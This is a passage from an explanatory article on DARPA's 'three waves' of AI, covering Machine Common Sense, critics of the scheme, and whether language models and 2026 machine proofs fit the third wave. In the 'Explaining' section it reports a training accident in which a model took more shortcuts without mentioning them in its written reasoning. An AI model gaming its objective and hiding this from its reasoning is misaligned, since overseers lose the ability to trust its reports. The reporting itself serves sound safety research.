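This program borrowed tests from developmental psychology, whereas Launchbury had not tied his four abilities to any test. Psychologists use infants' reactions to surprising events, such as one solid object seeming to pass through another, to infer what the infants expect. A machine watching a video of a similar event had to produce a measurable signal of surprise. At the next level, it had to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place, and at the highest level, it had to solve a problem.

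| Year | Infant milestones: prediction | Infant milestones: learning from experience | Infant milestones: problem solving | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | No target | No target | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | No target | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

The milestone percentages are the share of infant abilities on which a machine had to match human performance. The last column applies to the Web-reading systems, which answered five sets of questions from the Allen Institute for AI. DARPA was testing for third-wave abilities but left teams largely free to choose their methods. They could use symbols, probabilities, neural networks or any mixture, and could supply knowledge in advance or have the machine learn everything.

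Early tests found a wide gap between machines and infants. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted infant experiments to compare babies with machines. The task is to judge whether an agent's behavior is plausible given its goals and preferences. Recent deep-learning models failed to reason about this as infants do. Brenden Lake, who worked on the character-drawing study, was one of the researchers.

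*AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark, received funding from Machine Common Sense. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release "Common Sense AI" dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) describes the work and concludes that to reach human level a model "must acquire or have built-in representations of how agents plan". This supports the idea that contextual adaptation needs explanatory models, but "acquire" leaves open the possibility that a neural network could learn such representations from data, without engineers designing them.

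The program's most striking results came from robots. DARPA (2022) reported on three that learned entirely in simulation. A four-legged robot from the University of California, Berkeley, crossed varied terrain using only its sense of its own movement and position. Before training, a two-legged robot at Oregon State University fell immediately, but afterward it walked on a treadmill for several minutes with shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. University of Utah researchers developed a method that let a robot hand grasp unfamiliar objects more than 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for existing methods.

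These robots coped with conditions that nobody had specified in advance, and the Berkeley robot moved from simulation to real ground without further training. This is contextual adaptation in the ordinary sense, though each robot adapted within a single skill. DARPA did not credit any of the three results to an explanatory model. It emphasized that the Berkeley algorithm had learned without being given knowledge such as how the feet should move.

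DARPA's 2022 announcement gives no scores on the infant milestones or the Web-based questions, so the robots are not enough to judge whether the program was meeting its targets. Researchers on the Web-reading part of the program were training systems to forecast human actions up to 30 seconds ahead and building a symbolic store of knowledge that machines would write. The program's clearest contribution to the third wave was a set of tests for it, with definite standards for passing or failing.

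### Objections

In July 2018, the month DARPA announced AI Exploration, the blogger Peter Hankins wrote in the Conscious Entities post *Third Wave AI?* that the agency's new initiative "could be a bad mistake". He feared that demanding explanations people can follow would rule out useful technology slightly beyond human understanding. People can hold only a limited number of things in mind at once, and he believed computers had already devised chess strategies too complex for anyone to grasp intuitively.

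The Explainable AI results are evidence against Hankins's position on ordinary tasks. Guided Zoom made classifiers more accurate, and model induction does not alter the system it explains. But people can learn to identify birds and aircraft, so these results do not cover a machine that succeeds in ways nobody can follow. Any explanation of such a machine that was simple enough to understand would have to leave something out. Turek's finding that explanations can overload users also supports Hankins's premise about human limits.

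Hankins also asked where explainable recognition would come from when nobody knew how humans do it. Explainable AI could largely avoid this problem, because an explanation can help a radiologist predict what a machine will do without resembling anything in the radiologist's brain. The problem is harder to avoid for Machine Common Sense, which took infants as its model. DARPA acknowledged in its call that psychologists disagreed about whether infants' knowledge of objects, agents and places forms separate systems. The milestones record what infants can do and roughly when, but not how they do it, so they are useful for testing a machine but much less useful for building one.

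His last complaint was that the wave story is "a bit of a rhetorical trick" because it leaves out AI's dead ends and winters. He argued that this makes a third wave seem inevitable, so that people ask "only when and by whom, not whether and how". DARPA's wording sometimes encouraged this view, as when it wrote on its campaign page that a future of machines with explanatory models "will be realized" through third-wave technologies. Its research plans were more tentative. It called the AI Exploration projects high-risk and set targets for Machine Common Sense that teams could miss.

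In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) criticize military funding more broadly and do not discuss AI Next or the three waves. They assembled 7,187 Defense Department funding documents from 2007 to 2023 and identified a recurring argument they call "one small problem", in which the writer praises progress and then names a remaining limitation that justifies more research. Their main evidence comes from three series of basic-research grants covering many fields, but they also apply the idea to DARPA's calls for battlefield AI.

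AI Next fits the pattern. When DARPA announced the campaign, it credited its earlier research with self-driving cars, personal assistants and near-natural prosthetics, then turned to the second wave's failings. In its Machine Common Sense call, DARPA likewise praised "exciting new capabilities" before saying that machine reasoning "remains narrow and highly specialized". But anyone asking for research money has to say what remains unsolved, so the pattern doesn't show whether a limitation is real or a pretext. In this case, the infant tests showed that the limitation was real in 2021.

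Funding that continued regardless of results would be better evidence for the criticism, but the evidence of that is mixed. In March 2019, before Machine Common Sense had begun, DARPA planned to increase funding for its main applied AI project every year, to $188.9 million in 2024. It also told the program's bidders that it did not intend to base funding decisions mainly on the yearly targets. But both programs had fixed terms.

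Widder and colleagues also argue that the label "basic research" helps academics avoid moral questions about military uses. Machine Common Sense partly supports this. DARPA expected teams to do fundamental research, with no restrictions on publication, and much of the program concerned what babies understand. But when DARPA publicized the Berkeley robot, it said that adapting to terrain was essential for such robots to help military units carry loads.

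DARPA would answer its critics by appealing to military need. It argued that the armed forces could not deploy AI whose failures they did not understand, and that collecting and labeling enough training data was prohibitively expensive. Walker said the agency would build on private research while taking on problems that offered "too little financial return for industry in the short term". This is a good argument for making classifiers harder to fool, whether or not a third wave ever comes, but it is weaker support for the claim that explanatory models are the way to do it.

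DARPA has since added the notice "This program is now complete" to the campaign's web page. The notice does not include a completion date or explain how far the five areas met their aims, and the text above it still describes DARPA as "now creating the next wave of AI technologies".

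## Language models and the dispute over the third wave, 2020–2026

Large language models are hard to place in Launchbury's scheme. Engineers build them by statistical learning, the method of the second wave, yet the models do much of what he assigned to the third.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, that could come next. Training follows the same loop that Launchbury described for handwritten digits, with the token that actually came next as the known answer. The error is usually

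L = −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it).

The error is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or chemistry into the network, but a network that can correctly finish a chemistry student's answer must have learned something about chemistry. People disagree about what it has learned.

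### Second wave or third?

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* reported the views of Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office Launchbury had led. Turek put ChatGPT in the second wave, though he named no test it had failed, and said he had seen no successful example of the third. He described third-wave AI as a combination of rules and statistics, which is closer to GAO's wording than to DARPA's original definition. He thought the third wave was becoming more important because a system that doesn't understand the context of a goal may cause harmful side effects in pursuing it.

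A year later, in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Turek said he had never been more uncertain about which technical approach to AI was right. He explained the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained on more data will keep becoming more intelligent. Its supporters argue that to keep getting better at predicting the next token, a network has to build an underlying model of the world. Still, Turek doubted that existing methods would guarantee a world model good enough for human-level intelligence, and he expected new designs to be critical.

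Launchbury returned to the waves in a talk that Galois posted in December 2023. In the talk's abstract, he complained of the "many crazy claims" about ChatGPT and similar systems, and offered the scheme as a way to understand these systems and discuss how people might use them. The abstract does not assign language models to a wave.

Peter Voss, one of three people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, agreed with Turek. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) called language models the current pinnacle of the second wave and considered the third "still in its infancy". They identified the third wave with human-like general intelligence, which is much more than DARPA's definition requires. They considered the obvious candidate to be cognitive architectures, which are designs that try to include all the essential structures of a mind. Voss had a commercial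 interest in this conclusion, because his company, AIGO.ai, sells products based on such an architecture.

### Learning and adapting

Launchbury had wanted machines that could learn from one or two examples, and OpenAI's GPT-3 came closer to that in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues, showed that when a user put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, the model could often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its weights. But GPT-3 could learn from so few examples only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens. The character-drawing system had also studied other alphabets first, but it had used far less data.

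This ability also meets GAO's 2022 condition that a third-wave machine adjust without retraining, at least while the examples remain in the text the model is processing. Voss and Jovanović objected that this produces no lasting change, because a language model's internal representations stay fixed while people use it. Further training is an imperfect remedy because learning a new task can make a network worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

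Voss and Jovanović (2023) supported their case in *Concepts is All You Need* with an experiment from August 2023. They gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones. For example, they told the systems that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and later that she wants only a cat. They then asked 737 questions. Voss's own system, Aigo, answered 88.89 percent correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35.33 percent, and GPT-4 scored below 1 percent.

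The company designed this test around its product's main strength. The version of GPT-4 it used could hold only 8,000 tokens at a time, so the model may have lost the facts before reaching most of the questions. Claude 2 could hold 100,000 tokens, so its low score is better evidence of a real weakness, but both models are now more than three years old. The objection about fixed weights is less dated than the scores. A model that starts each conversation from the same weights does not count as third-wave AI if the third wave is defined as continual learning, as it was in the Cogitai post.

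### Reasoning and abstracting

Launchbury rated second-wave systems as having minimal ability to reason and no new ability to abstract. Mathematics now provides strong evidence that this is no longer true of systems built on language models. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), settles a question that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. PSI used its own research system, running a non-public Anthropic model.

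The question was whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. After T looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer could estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the unread bit that affects it most, until the remaining bits hardly affect it. This works quickly only if there is always a bit that matters enough.

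Mathematicians measure how much bit i matters by its influence:

Infᵢ(f) = the average, over all inputs x, of [f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)]².

In PSI's example, f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit's influence is 0.01. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that a polynomial of degree d and variance v always has a bit whose influence is at least some fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. If the conjecture is true, the ordinary computer never needs exponentially more looks, except on a small fraction of strings.

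PSI's system completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August 2026 read the proof and told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work" in two branches of mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that they also wrote an exposition of the proof for other experts.

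In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026) covered the news under the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, using a dismissive 2021 term for language models.

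First-wave systems specialized in long chains of correct deductions, and in these cases systems running statistically trained models found such chains themselves. Combining ideas from different branches of mathematics is also abstraction in one of Launchbury's senses, that of carrying knowledge from one domain to another. However, the branches are closely related, and he had asked for knowledge to move "dramatically" between domains. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. Aaronson wrote that he did not know what PSI's surrounding software had added.

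### Explaining

A language model can easily mention the ears, paws and fur, as Launchbury wanted in his cat example, but he was asking why the system had decided on "cat". The model may describe the cat correctly and still misstate how it reached its decision. At the CSIS event, the host, Gregory Allen, said that the explanations language models give often bear no resemblance to the actual cause of their answers. Turek agreed that explaining these models still needed a lot of work.

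Google later documented a case in which training made such accounts less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not normally penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident shows that a reader cannot assume written reasoning is complete, though it does not show that such reasoning is usually misleading.

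A proof offers a different kind of explanation, showing why a theorem is true whatever went on inside the machine that found it. People may still struggle to follow it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on that conjecture, found the text of its proof unclear and full of references to earlier work, without explanations of why that work applied. Hankins had anticipated this situation in 2018, in which a machine succeeds in ways people can't readily follow. With effort, specialists can sometimes understand such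 proofs, as they did with the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

### Reliability

Launchbury's phrase "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" still describes language models fairly well, although the tasks they can do have become much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025.

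By definition, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length. Such a model can be very useful to a programmer who can run tests and try again, but much less useful to a military commander who gets one attempt. Turek made the same distinction between summarizing documents and recommending life-or-death decisions.

The weakness that Launchbury illustrated with a panda can also be exploited with physical objects. Turek told CSIS that a specially designed sticker can make an image-recognition system miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA's GARD program had developed defenses, some with Google researchers, and had given tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek did not claim that these defenses had solved the problem.

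### Three readings of the evidence

Turek held in 2023 that the third wave had not come, and Voss and Jovanović held the same view. Vincent Carchidi, a defense analyst, made the same case to policymakers in 2025 in *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*. He argued that machine learning has persistent shortcomings in reasoning, abstraction, factual accuracy and depth of analysis, and that more data and computing power will not fix them. He wanted the government to fund neurosymbolic AI instead of treating access to chips and energy as the measure of AI leadership.

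Carchidi's best argument was a comparison with DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which began in 1983 and aimed to create a general expert system that could serve many military purposes. The program made progress on narrower applications such as speech recognition, but DARPA had scaled back its ambitions by 1988, and the program was over by 1993. Carchidi saw the same sense of inevitability around machine learning. The comparison is a good reason to distrust promises about machine learning, but it cannot show that machine learning has the same limits as expert systems. The proofs of 2026 are also strong evidence against the claim that machine learning cannot reason, though they do little to weaken the complaint that it is unreliable.

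A second reading is that much of what Launchbury forecast has arrived, but through second-wave methods rather than the methods he expected. Its main argument comes from the scaling hypothesis. If good prediction requires a model of the world, a network will acquire one during training, and nobody has to design it. The handwriting results are a small precedent, because a neural network with no model of the pen eventually beat the system that had one.

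Launchbury, however, allowed for the system to learn the explanatory model instead of getting it from engineers. He said that "the system, over time, will learn how that model should be structured". If a language model has learned a model of how things come about, it may fit his description of how third-wave systems would be built as well as what they could do, and his forecast would be more accurate than this reading allows. If it has learned only a very large set of correlations, it has the abilities he described without the explanatory model. Performance alone can't show which is true, so finding out means examining the models' internal workings. Turek told DefenseScoop that researchers did not comprehensively understand what large models know.

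On the third reading, a language model and its tools form one system. Near the end of his talk, Launchbury said that the first two waves would not be sufficient alone and that DARPA saw "the need to bring them together". This combination goes beyond DARPA's two-part definition, and it fits recent mathematics well. A statistical model proposes a proof, and Lean, which applies fixed logical rules, accepts or rejects it. The model can fail many times without harm because Lean rejects the failed attempts, so the accepted proofs are reliable even though the model is individually unreliable.

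Turek speculated that strong entries in the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition to find and fix flaws in open-source software, might similarly combine language models with older symbolic tools for analyzing code. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided the models. According to Allen, no team had used machine learning in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, Launchbury's example of first-wave success.

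Launchbury's own company, Galois, now works this way. Its paper *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a tool that uses a language model to write specifications for C code. OpenAI's o3 produced them for 28 of the 31 suitable functions on the first attempt, and for all but one within three attempts. Galois markets AI combined with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving software correct, on the grounds that AI "is not reliable or trustworthy on its own". It therefore has a commercial interest in the third reading, just as Voss had in the first.

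Voss and Jovanović rejected this reading in advance, writing that the third wave is "not just a mashup" of the first two. They have a point, since Lean can reject an invalid proof step but has no model of what causes events in the world. Its rules also apply only where someone can state formally what counts as correct, and no one can do that for judging whether a dark shape ahead of a car is a shadow or a rock.

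Whether a system belongs to the third wave therefore depends on whether one defines the wave by what systems can do or by how they are built. PSI's system has a strong claim within mathematics if ability is the test, and the answer for other fields will vary with the evidence. The proof does not settle the question if the test is construction, because it does not show whether the network built an explanatory model or whether a network with an attached checker counts as one system.

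### What DARPA did next

DARPA's next initiative, AI Forward, which it conceived before ChatGPT's release, kept the wave language but made trustworthiness the main aim. Turek compared AI engineering to building a bridge, driving trucks over it to see whether it falls down, and rebuilding it until it doesn't. DARPA wanted a theory for predicting how a system will behave, methods for building one from parts whose behavior engineers understand, and better cooperation between people and machines.

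About 200 people attended two workshops in the summer of 2023. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who then directed Launchbury's old office, said the participants had narrowed some 800 ideas to 35. The most popular themes included aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and values, and defending against attacks that use AI. One proposal was to add friction to the use of AI so that people would not accept its answers just because they sounded confident. As a result of the workshops, DARPA planned three short exploratory projects, one more than it had intended.

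A separate program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), directly tested the idea of joining the first two waves. It began in fiscal year 2023 and aimed to integrate neural networks deeply with symbolic reasoning, in the hope that the resulting systems would cope with situations unlike their training data and provide evidence that people could trust them. According to Carchidi's article *Intelligent Partnership in War*, published by Forecast International, ANSR's budget rose from $9.6 million in 2023 to $19 million in 2025, with $4 million planned for 2026. Carchidi attributed the drop to a budget reorganization and probably to the program nearing its end, so it is not a sign of failure.

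Carchidi reported no results, but argued that ANSR would be unnecessary if language models had already secured the future of AI as a partner in defense. But a research agency funds alternatives because it does not know which will work. Carchidi also called the arrival of third-wave techniques "merely a question of when, and by whom". Hankins had criticized the wave story for encouraging almost exactly this assumption. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, from a similar project, was more cautious. It predicted that neurosymbolic AI would make engineered systems safer and easier to verify, but acknowledged that nobody had yet substantiated such claims "in convincing, scaled examples".

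AI Forge, a later program run with the National Science Foundation, funds university research on three problems: interpretability, or understanding what happens inside a model; AI control, or keeping a system within the limits its operators set; and robustness against deliberate attack. Companies, universities and government agencies choose the projects together through a forum that a nonprofit administers. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information from potential participants. Launchbury had illustrated the problems of interpretability and robustness with the cat and the panda, but DARPA's description of the program does not mention waves.

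The older vocabulary was still on DARPA's website in May 2026. The page for AI Forward, *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, included the aim of pushing "beyond second-wave machine learning techniques" toward reasoning about context. Because that wording dates from the earlier initiative, it shows that DARPA has not withdrawn the scheme, but not that the agency still uses it to plan new programs.
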